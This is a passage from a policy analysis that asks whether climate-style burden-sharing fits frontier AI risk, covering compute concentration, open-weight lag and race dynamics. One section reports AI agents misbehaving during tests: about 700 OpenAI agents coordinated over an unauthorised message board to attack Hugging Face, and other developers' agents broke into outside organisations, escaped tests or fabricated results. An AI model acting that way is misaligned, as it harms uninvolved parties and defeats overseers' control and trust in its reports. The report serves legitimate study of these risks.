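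A race with a clear leader fits none of the three rules. Hirshleifer's formula weights a contribution by whether it is the smallest, the largest or somewhere in between, but in this race the weight depends on which developer makes it. A team that is more than 1 ahead of all the others in capability wins at any safety level it chooses, so that level decides the outcome, however careful the other teams are. If the teams draw level, the race becomes a weakest-link problem, even if the technology stays the same.

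Varian notes in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that many systems mix the three rules. He also shows that as contributors with different costs join, reliability rises under summation and falls under the weakest-link rule, so the effect of adding contributors depends on the mix.

AI risk is a mixture of this kind because a catastrophe could happen in several ways, and the same company may be involved in more than one. If a company publishes the best available test for dangerous behaviour, every developer can use it, so one company's effort helps them all. But if that company is also training a frontier system in a close race with two rivals, its own precautions may do little to reduce the risk when one of the rivals takes none.

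## How concentrated is the risk from advanced AI?

In the invented example with 23 developers, the riskiest one accounted for nearly half of the total risk. Real developers may not differ that much. Nobody can measure the danger each of them creates, so researchers have to rely on things they can estimate, mainly how capable each developer's systems are and how much computing power it uses.

### How many developers are at the frontier?

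A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability then available, so the number of frontier developers depends on what counts as near. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data up to late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored highest, at 159. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta each had a system within five points of that. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within ten points, bringing the total to at least seven developers. For scale, eight points is about the gap between GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

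Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report* that 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its systems become more capable. The count is a loose measure of concentration because it includes any company that chose to write a framework and misses any that trains powerful systems without one.

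Even a dozen is far fewer than the more than 190 parties to the Paris Agreement. The top four developers also belong to American companies, so one government has authority over all of them. But the policy institute Chatham House argues that private companies, rather than states, increasingly control access to frontier models and the computing power behind them.

### Computing power by company and country

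Developers train and run their systems on specialised chips. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s, a widely used model, based on how many operations each can perform per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025. The last column below shows each estimate as a share of 16 million, the central estimate of the world's working total in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

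| Developer | H100 equivalents used (median) | 90 per cent range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

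Together the five developers used about 38 per cent of the world total, which is uncertain because nobody knows how long chips wait between sale and use. If the delay is six months rather than three, the total falls to 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half. Much of the rest probably runs recommendation systems for advertising and social media, smaller companies' language models, and AI for images, biology or robotics.

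The distribution among countries is far more uneven. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips China makes itself. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new computing power was 78 per cent, according to a Taiwanese news report (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

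Computing power is more concentrated than greenhouse gas emissions. The two leading countries have more than four fifths of the world's computing power, while the two largest emitters account for about two fifths of emissions, with China now at roughly 30 per cent and the United States at about 11 per cent. In Keohane and Victor's older figures, the top two emitters' share was about a third.

Economists often summarise such shares by squaring each one and adding the results. One divided by this sum gives the number of equal-sized countries that would be just as concentrated. For computing power, the American and Chinese shares alone give 0.72² + 0.10², or 0.53, and the remaining countries add very little, so the concentration is equivalent to slightly fewer than two equal countries. For emissions, the equivalent number is between six and ten, depending on how the other countries divide the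 remaining 59 per cent.

Among developers, however, computing power is no more concentrated than emissions are among countries. The five developers' combined share of 38 per cent is close to the combined share of emissions from China and the United States. Developers' share of all computing power is therefore not enough to show that a few of them create most of the catastrophic risk.

The risk from AI does not rise with the total number of chips in the way that warming rises with total emissions. A million cars do the same damage to the climate whether one company or a million households own them, but a million chips divided among a thousand companies would not ordinarily let any of them train a frontier system. The total also includes chips that select advertisements, which add nothing to the chance that someone loses control of a very capable system. If that kind of accident requires a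 system near the top of the capability range, the relevant number is how many developers can build one, which is between four and twelve.

### What the figures leave out

Ranking companies by the computing power they own gives a third list. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use and rent most of it from these companies and others. Chipmaking is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. These companies could help a government restrict who trains which models, but their own activities are not necessarily the main source of danger.

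Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the ownership data do not record where chips are, and an American company may put its data centres abroad. The data also omit chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled in by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

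Even an exact count of computing power would be a poor guide to capability. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, more than double the ratio that Epoch AI's shares imply. Yet the best Chinese systems are only about six months behind. Developers with fewer chips can use them more efficiently and learn from what the leaders have shown to be possible.

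Capability is a poor guide to risk. Two developers with equally capable systems may differ greatly in how carefully they test them, how well they guard them and how many people can use them. Every tonne of emissions causes warming, whereas no one knows how much danger a million chips create. National emissions figures do have gaps, since they usually assign a tonne to the country that burns the fuel, even if people elsewhere buy the goods.

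### An attack from inside a test

The clearest case so far of one developer's activity harming an outsider came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers and had no part in the test.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on controlling them, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging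 Face, according to a summary of the findings by Greenblatt (2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which adds that earlier accounts had mentioned only one or two agents.

The seven hundred attackers were a single source of risk because they all belonged to OpenAI, which had set up the test and could have stopped it. Greater caution at other companies would not have made the attack less likely. Hugging Face could defend itself, but it couldn't take precautions on OpenAI's behalf.

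The evidence is limited because the investigators had only six days and worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI chose which dates counted as part of the incident. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has still not disclosed everything about the incident.

Other developers besides OpenAI have had such failures. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, and Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches. According to The Decoder, METR has recorded 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or fabricated results.

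The OpenAI and Anthropic cases both happened during tests of hacking ability. Developers run these tests to find dangerous capabilities before release, so a precaution was itself a source of danger. If several developers hire the same outside company to build or run their tests, a mistake in its set-up can cause failures at all of them, like the flawed shared tool in the earlier example.

The 44 incidents may have one underlying cause, perhaps a training method that rewards agents for passing a test by any means, or many unrelated ones. The count alone can't show which. Ranking developers by their number of incidents is also unreliable, since a company that looks harder and publishes more will appear worse. METR wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That could show whether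 the same flaw contributed to incidents at several companies.

These incidents show that systems under test at one developer can harm people with no connection to it. None was a global catastrophe, and they do not show that the harm could extend to everyone. An investigator writing in the blog Planned Obsolescence called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, the danger would still begin with the few developers whose agents are the most capable.

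### How long does a lead last?

Those developers' lead may be short. Some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, while closed models are available only through services the developer controls. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows roughly how soon a frontier capability becomes available to everyone.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took that day's best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The lag was six months if the open-weight model's central score had to be higher than the older leader's. Both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on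 public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a separate estimate for hacking in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second result, which comes from fewer tests, and warns that neither result applies beyond hacking. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives an October 2026 estimate for Z.ai's next model.

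| Estimate | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates show no clear trend, since the general gap grew slightly while AISI's estimate of the hacking gap shrank. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving fast. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

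The cost of building the next frontier system may keep rising, and fewer companies may be able to afford it, even as last year's abilities become cheap and common. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their supply each year, while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five, though Epoch AI doubts that the chip industry could sustain this growth for long.

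### What diffusion would change

Suppose a new capability gives anyone who has it a 0.01 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, independently of everyone else. If five developers have it, the total risk is 0.05 per cent a year. If one of them publishes it and 10,000 people use it, the total risk rises to 63 per cent. To bring the risk down to 1 per cent, all but about 100 of those users would have to stop using the capability.

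Once a model has been published, the problem looks more like climate change in one respect. There are many tiny sources, and removing any one of them reduces the expected harm by about the same amount. A government could, in theory, ask every country to reduce its number of dangerous users by an agreed proportion, but it would not know who they were. They are harder to find than power stations, which stay in one place and need deliveries of fuel, because anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it and run it in private.

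Before a capability is published, containing it is closer to a weakest-link problem, because any developer that has it can undo the others' restraint by releasing it openly. AISI stresses that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw access. A few companies still make the decisions that matter most, but they now include publishers of open-weight models as well as the leading developers.

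When a frontier developer discovers a dangerous capability, the lag gives everyone else some warning. Defenders currently have perhaps four to seven months to prepare before the same hacking ability is available without safeguards. If the leader slows down, defenders may gain time, but its followers may also catch up, which would shorten the warning.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a criminal group can. The spread of open models is less dangerous if Delangue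 is right, but either way it gives more people the ability to do harm.

### Harm that accumulates

The argument so far has assumed that catastrophe comes as one event. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view. On the accumulative view, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption, gradually weaken the institutions a society depends on. Eventually a shock that the society would once have survived triggers a collapse it cannot recover from, but the earlier damage is most of the cause.

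*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without any sudden event. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do more of this work, companies and governments will have less reason to consider what people want. No AI system needs to rebel for this to happen, and each replacement may look sensible to whoever makes it.

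Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting and owning property would still protect people once they had lost their economic importance. States that live off oil revenue lend this some support, since a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can more easily ignore them. But some, such as Norway, have remained democratic, so the outcome may depend on how strong a country's institutions are beforehand. No country has yet automated enough of its economy to test the argument directly.

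Responsibility for this sort of harm is much more widely spread. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat it as a systemic risk, which arises from how AI fits into society and which no single actor intends. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses them, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably less than a tenth. This inequality is similar to the kind that climate negotiators deal with.

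The incentives are similar too. Suppose that each of 1,000 companies can save $50,000 by replacing human judgement with an AI system, and that each replacement weakens shared institutions at a cost of $100 to every company. Each company bears only $100 of the $100,000 in damage that its own replacement causes, so all of them make the change, and each ends up $50,000 worse off than if none had. Emissions create the same free-riding problem, so burden-sharing would at least address the right problem here.

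Climate-style burden-sharing would be hard to apply to AI because AI risk has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, into which other greenhouse gases can be converted. Ten thousand shops that use AI to answer customers may matter less than one army that uses it in place of soldiers. The effects also interact. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, companies that need fewer workers can put more money into influencing governments, which then have less reason to protect the workers who remain. The harm from one deployment therefore depends on what has happened elsewhere in society, so simply adding up deployments would not measure the total harm.

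A few developers also supply the AI models that many organisations use. The developer of a closed model running in thousands of organisations can change its behaviour in all of them with one update, for better or worse, whereas an oil company cannot reduce the carbon in fuel it has already sold. These few developers could therefore prevent much of the harm caused by how their models behave. They have less influence when an organisation runs its own copy of an open-weight model, or when the harm comes from an organisation's decision to replace people with AI.

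## Which parts of climate burden-sharing fail for frontier AI?

Burden-sharing exists to overcome free riding, and harm that builds up from many small uses of AI at least creates that problem. Burden-sharing is harder to apply to a catastrophe caused by one frontier system. Each part of a climate agreement relies on some fact about emissions that may have no equivalent in frontier AI.

| Part of a climate agreement | What it needs | Nearest equivalent at the AI frontier |
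|---|---|---|
| A common unit | A quantity that officials can measure and add up | Test scores and counts of chips |
| Offsets and trade | Proof that a cut in one country makes up for emissions in another | None |
| Near-universal membership | Sources of emissions in almost every country | A few developers, mostly in two countries |
| Pledges renewed every five years | Change slow enough for the next round to correct mistakes | Abilities that may double several times a year |
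| Countries that act first | Others undo only part of what they achieve | A rival that may undo all of it, or may follow |

### A unit to count in

Climate negotiators can compare pledges because they can convert most of them into tonnes of emissions, but AI safety has no common unit. According to the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), words such as "safety" and "fairness" have no agreed definition or measure. The main international standards bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018, but they wrote most of them to answer specific questions and without a common vocabulary.

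The gap remains two years later. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that a new UN scientific panel found no robust way to evaluate autonomous AI agents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls for "comparable evaluation criteria", which suggests that governments still lack them.

Even a good test produces a rate, but countries can only share out a quantity. Suppose developer A's system refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests and developer B's refuses 90 per cent. If A's system receives a million such requests a year and B's receives 20,000, A's carries out 10,000 of them and B's only 2,000, even though A's has the better score. To turn a refusal rate into a quantity of harm, an official would also need to know how many people will try to misuse the system and how much harm each could do.

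Avoiding a tonne of greenhouse gas emissions always helps the climate, but some AI safety work also makes AI systems more powerful. Blomquist and colleagues call this the safety-capability paradox. Research into how a system works internally can help people supervise it, but it can also help them build a stronger one. Shutdown mechanisms and plans for handling incidents are easier to separate from capability. Companies can exploit the overlap by presenting capability gains as safety gains, known as safety-washing. A country that pledged money for safety research could therefore keep its pledge and still increase the danger.

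Chips are easier to count, but the total is of little use. If every country cut its stock of AI chips by a tenth, the largest companies would still have enough to train a frontier system. A limit on the computing power any one developer may use for training could reduce the danger, but it would apply to individual projects, leaving no total to divide among countries.

### Can one developer's care offset another's risk?

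Countries could in principle trade small, independent AI risks as they trade emissions, since the same amount of risk matters about equally whichever developer creates it. But it is hard to produce a risk certificate that anyone should trust.

Suppose two developers in different countries each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. One hires more testers, which lowers its risk to 1 per cent, and its government sells the credit to the other country. The second developer then releases a system it has barely tested. If this raises its risk to 3 per cent, the combined risk stays about the same, but if its risk rises to 6 per cent, the combined risk grows by about three points. Whoever certifies the credit has no record of past catastrophes from which to tell the two cases apart.

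The first developer also started with only 2 points of risk, so even eliminating all of it could not have offset a 4-point increase at the second. If both systems contain the same flaw, extra care by one developer may reduce the total risk even less.

Governments can make up for a bad carbon credit later, but a bad safety credit could permit the release of a system that causes a catastrophe. Countries could still pay for precautions at a dangerous developer, as they pay for cleaner power stations abroad, but they should not receive permission to create an equal risk elsewhere in return.

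### Who has to take part?

The UN advisory body examined seven AI initiatives that governments had launched outside the United Nations. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 countries in the African group. A climate treaty with such gaps would leave out many growing sources of emissions. But the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which are not among the 118, so the rules for those developers would have been the same if all 118 had signed.

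Counting signatures can therefore mislead. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park but not the ministerial statement from Seoul six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse. For frontier risk, China's absence matters far more than that of the other four. Harvard International Review raises the same concern about the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI. The largest contributors to AI risk might stay out, as the United States stayed out of Kyoto, though Kyoto's remaining members could at least count their own emissions cuts. Critics also say the convention makes too many exceptions for private and military activities.

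There is still a serious argument for universal membership. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) warns that a regulatory gap in any one country could endanger the whole world. It calls this the "barrel effect", after a barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. A developer that dislikes one country's rules could move its work to a country with weaker ones, which Blomquist and colleagues call regulatory flight.

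This argument is strongest for countries that could host a frontier project, which needs huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and scarce specialists. According to the UN advisory body, none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country in 2024. If frontier systems keep getting more expensive, their developers may still have few countries to take refuge in, even as older AI abilities spread everywhere. Wide membership matters more for controlling those older abilities.

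Countries without frontier developers still have a claim to be heard, because a catastrophe would harm them too. Their consent can make rules more legitimate, and perhaps easier to enforce if developers need their markets or their help investigating incidents. In July 2026 the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Chatham House concludes that the approach proposed there cannot counter American and Chinese dominance, but could strengthen other countries' collective position through shared safety baselines and links between existing initiatives.

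### Five years between pledges

Researchers often describe an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. In May 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80% of the time.

If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubled every four months, it would double fifteen times in a five-year pledge cycle, growing by a factor of 32,768. Systems that could manage one hour of work at the start could manage about 16 working years at the end. This calculation is not a forecast, since growth may slow and METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The factor would be about 380 if doubling took seven months, the average between 2019 and 2025, and 32 if it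 took a year.

If governments renewed AI pledges every five years, as they do climate pledges, they might return to find that their pledges covered systems nobody used any more. Climate negotiators face much the same problem at each round, although the damage from pledging too little is hard to reverse. In five years at current rates, the world emits about 200 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, which adds roughly 0.09°C of warming and uses up about 15 per cent of the carbon budget that remained in 2020 for an even chance of staying below 2°C.

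According to a 2026 article in Resources, a magazine on environmental and energy policy, the greatest climate risks lie decades or centuries ahead, whereas some AI experts describe catastrophes that could happen within several years. But the time between reviews is the easiest part of a climate agreement to change. Governments could review AI commitments every few months, or whenever a system passes a certain test. They would still lack a common unit of measurement, however, and each review would need evaluators who could keep up.

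### When a rival fills the gap

A country that cuts its emissions may cause others to emit more, which economists call leakage. If it closes steelworks that emit 10 million tonnes a year and foreign steelworks emit 2 million more as a result, the country loses a fifth of its cut. In most of their models, leakage is well below 100 per cent, so acting alone still helps the climate. A government can also charge importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods, as the European Union has begun to do.

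With AI, leakage could exceed 100 per cent, meaning that one developer's restraint could increase the total risk. Suppose two developers are racing, and the winner's system determines whether there is a catastrophe. The leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and its system would have a 2 per cent chance of causing one. If it holds back for more testing, that risk falls to 1 per cent, but its chance of winning falls to 40 per cent. Holding back would then increase the total risk if the rival's system had more than a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

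| The rival's system | Total risk if the leader presses on | Total risk if the leader holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk, whatever the leader does | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| 2% risk, whatever the leader does | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 10% risk, falling to 3% if the leader holds back | 3.6% | 2.2% |

In the first row, the leader's restraint cuts the risk from its own side by 1.2 points but raises the risk from the rival's side by 4 points, a leakage of more than 300 per cent. In the second row, leakage is about two thirds, and restraint is still worthwhile. In the third, the rival feels less pressure and takes more care, so restraint lowers total risk by more than it lowers the risk from the leader's own side.

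People who oppose a slowdown usually have the first row in mind. Chatham House notes that they answer calls for a moratorium by citing the strategic advantage the winner might gain. Harvard International Review reports that many Americans expect tighter rules to help Chinese firms, while others consider the fear unfounded because China regulates its own companies strictly and the United States restricts their access to chips. The argument for pressing on therefore depends on how careful the rival is, how close it is and how it would respond. A leader also has an interest in believing that its rival is reckless.

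A measure like a carbon border charge would not solve this problem. A government can keep a foreign AI product out of its market or refuse to sell chips to the product's maker, but neither step removes a rival state's reason to build a system for its own military or economic use.

### Should responsibilities differ?

The climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities appeals for AI because a few rich organisations create most of the danger, while everyone is exposed to it. Poorer countries also have reason to fear that safety rules will hold back their development. Blomquist and colleagues compare this fear with the worry about industrialisation that led climate negotiators to adopt the principle. They add that promises of future abundance from AI do not justify ignoring who gains and who loses now.

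The United Nations' comparison of AI with climate change is based on the same concern about uneven costs. The UN advisory body holds that advanced economies have the ability and a duty to help other countries build their AI capacity. The World Internet Conference finds that, relative to income per person, AI chips and similar equipment often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed countries.

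But Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling AI safety a global public good may dilute accountability. At present, people can say that the leading developers and their governments must act. If safety becomes everyone's responsibility, a government could meet its agreed share, publish a progress report, and still do nothing about the most dangerous project in its territory. Every other government could do the same, and it would be unclear whom to blame.

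A defender of the principle can reply that "differentiated" responsibilities allow a treaty to assign almost all the work at the frontier to the few states with frontier developers. That would avoid the dilution, but it would leave only the cost of the work to be shared.

Applying the three ideas for dividing climate effort to an invented AI example shows the difference. Country A's developers account for 8 percentage points of catastrophic risk, country B's for 2 and country C's for none. The governments treat these risks as small enough to add and agree to halve the total of 10 points. Country A has 75 per cent of past computing power, 40 per cent of income and 10 per cent of population. Country B has 20 per cent of each, and country C has 5, 40 and 70 per cent respectively. As in the climate example, the equal-per-person rule gives each country a share of the remaining risk.

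| Sharing rule | Owed by A (points) | Owed by B (points) | Owed by C (points) | Reduction if each acts only at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past computing power | 3.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| Ability to pay | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Equal per person | 7.5 | 1 | −3.5 | 8.5, if C builds nothing |

In the climate example, every rule led to the same total cut, because countries could pay for cuts anywhere and count the tonnes. With frontier AI, the choice of rule changes how safe the world becomes. Under the ability-to-pay rule, C owes 2 points of risk reduction but has no risk of its own to remove, and no one can certify a reduction it buys from A.

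Assigning burdens by past responsibility would select roughly the right countries, but for a doubtful reason. Carbon dioxide from 1950 is still warming the planet, whereas an AI system that its developer has withdrawn no longer endangers anyone. Under this rule, a developer that had stopped building frontier AI would keep its obligations, while a newcomer with a very dangerous system would have almost none. Open-weight models are an exception, since past releases remain available. The common objection that early polluters didn't know their emissions were harmful is weaker for AI, since several leading developers have warned of the dangers themselves.

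Equal shares make the least sense. The world can still allow some emissions, but there is no safe quantity of catastrophic risk. Under the equal-per-person rule, C gains a right to create 3.5 points of danger for everyone else. If about 190 countries each had the right to run an independent risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 17 per cent. Equal claims to the benefits of AI, such as access to useful systems or a share of the profits, are far more plausible.

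Ability to pay is a poor guide to which country should take precautions, though it is a reasonable basis for dividing the bill. If testing and securing A's systems costs $10 billion, the three countries can split that sum however they like, and the work will still be done on the systems that pose the danger.

### Who pays for restraint?

A developer that delays a system loses revenue on top of paying testers, and people elsewhere wait longer for any good the system would have done, perhaps a new medicine or cheaper legal advice. Many of these people live in countries with no influence over frontier AI.

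Suppose delaying a system for a year lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the catastrophe would cause losses worth $200 trillion. The expected benefit of waiting is $200 billion. The developer's home country receives a quarter of this, or $50 billion, but gives up $60 billion in profits. The rest of the world receives $150 billion and gives up $40 billion in benefits from the system. The world gains $100 billion from the delay, but the home country loses $10 billion, so it will refuse to wait. If other countries pay it more than $10 billion and less than $110 billion, both sides gain.

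Dividing that payment among the other countries is an ordinary burden-sharing problem, and the climate arguments about income and history apply to it. But paying developers to be careful rewards them for creating a danger, and others may start dangerous projects in the hope of being paid to stop. The rule that a polluter should bear the cost of its own pollution would instead put the whole $60 billion on the developer and its home country. That is arguably fairer, but someone would have to enforce it against a powerful state.

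The payers would also need to know that the developer had stopped. That would require access to data centres and to records of what the developer trained there, whereas someone paying for emissions cuts can check whether a coal plant is running.

Some of the compensation should probably go to poorer countries that would have to wait for useful systems. The UN advisory body suggests a global fund for AI capacity and puts the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind. The upper figure is less than 1 per cent of what private investors put into AI in 2023. The money would pay for training, data and computing power. This would help people use AI, make the arrangement fairer and perhaps build support for the rules, but it would not in itself make a frontier system safer. Climate finance, by contrast, can pay directly for the emissions cuts that a climate treaty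 seeks.

Rich countries might raise more by taxing AI profits. The article in Resources proposes that the American government put some of the revenue into a permanent fund, as Alaska and Norway do with oil money, and reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for such a fund. A national fund would help only that country's citizens, so compensating people elsewhere would require sharing some of the revenue internationally. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single framework for both common evaluation of frontier models and fairer access to AI.

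Safety research raises a smaller question of the same kind, because one company pays for the research but its competitors can use the results. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may do less research if they are expected to give their findings away. Governments could split the cost among themselves, since research results, unlike precautions at a particular laboratory, can be useful no matter where the work is done.

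### Are a few parties easier to bring together?

The concentration of frontier AI might make cooperation easier. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that some groups are "privileged", because at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it even if nobody else contributes. Suppose a precaution costs $30 billion and is worth $200 billion to the world. A country that receives a quarter of the benefit gains $50 billion, so it will pay the whole cost. One country acting alone cannot solve the climate problem, because emissions come from too many countries, but two governments have authority over most of the leading AI developers.

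Blomquist and colleagues accept that a great power might protect others while pursuing its own interests, for instance by setting strict standards at home, but they warn that if each power acts alone, competition could undo some of the benefit. If the precaution in the example also costs the country a technological lead that it values at $40 billion, the total cost is $70 billion, and the country will not act. Olson's argument works best when members care about how much they gain rather than whether they gain more than a rival.

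The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) models this rivalry as a game. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The post ranks each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for each of two players and for humanity.

| Choices | Player A | Player B | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate on safety | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A races, B cooperates | 4 | 1 | 2 |
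| A cooperates, B races | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, so even with only two players, both race, which is the worst result for humanity. In act65's account, climate change starts as the same dilemma but later becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other does too. This happens because damage accumulates visibly, countries interact repeatedly, and polluting becomes less rewarding. In AI, by contrast, a lead doesn't lose its value with use, much of what a developer does is hidden from its rivals, and the race may have only one round.

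This contrast overstates the difference between climate and AI. As climate damage worsens, avoiding each tonne of emissions becomes more valuable, but a small country still receives only a tiny share of that value, so it can keep free riding even in a much hotter world. AI developers can respond to one another's releases, so their race is unlikely to have only one round. Nuclear powers faced a similar prize and still agreed on test bans and limits on the spread of weapons. act65 replies that the nuclear powers had advantages AI rivals lack, including the ability to retaliate after an attack, tests that others could detect, and decades to negotiate.

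The essay's most important concession is that winning the race may bring no prize. Racing is the best choice only if the winner can control what it builds, and rushing makes that less likely. Suppose, using invented values, that winning alone is worth 100 to a player, mutual restraint 60 and a catastrophe −100. If the other side holds back, racing is worth less than restraint once the chance that it causes a catastrophe exceeds 20 per cent. If a catastrophe is worth −900, the threshold falls to 4 per cent. Above the threshold, two careful rivals have no reason to break an agreement, although either may still race if it expects the other to.

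Governments' beliefs about the danger therefore matter at least as much as the number of governments negotiating. If both think they can win a race, they will compete just as hard for an illusory prize as for a real one. There are some signs of shared concern. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers, even as they compete over chips and supply chains. The American and Chinese leaders had already agreed in 2024 that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

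Neither side lost a lead by making that promise. Slowing a frontier project might mean losing one, and each side would want proof that the other had slowed too. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* favours the climate model but would add testing, limits and verification for this reason. Verification should be cheaper than in climate policy because there are few developers to inspect, but it must be much more reliable because one hidden project could cause the catastrophe.

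## Do voluntary pledges deliver, in climate policy and in experiments?

The Paris Agreement has been in force since 2016, long enough to show what governments do when they choose their own commitments and face no penalty for missing them. Climate policy is the easy case for voluntary pledges, because each country's cuts count in full whatever the others do. Laboratory experiments show how people behave under less favorable rules, some of which are closer to conditions at the AI frontier.

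### The record of the Paris Agreement

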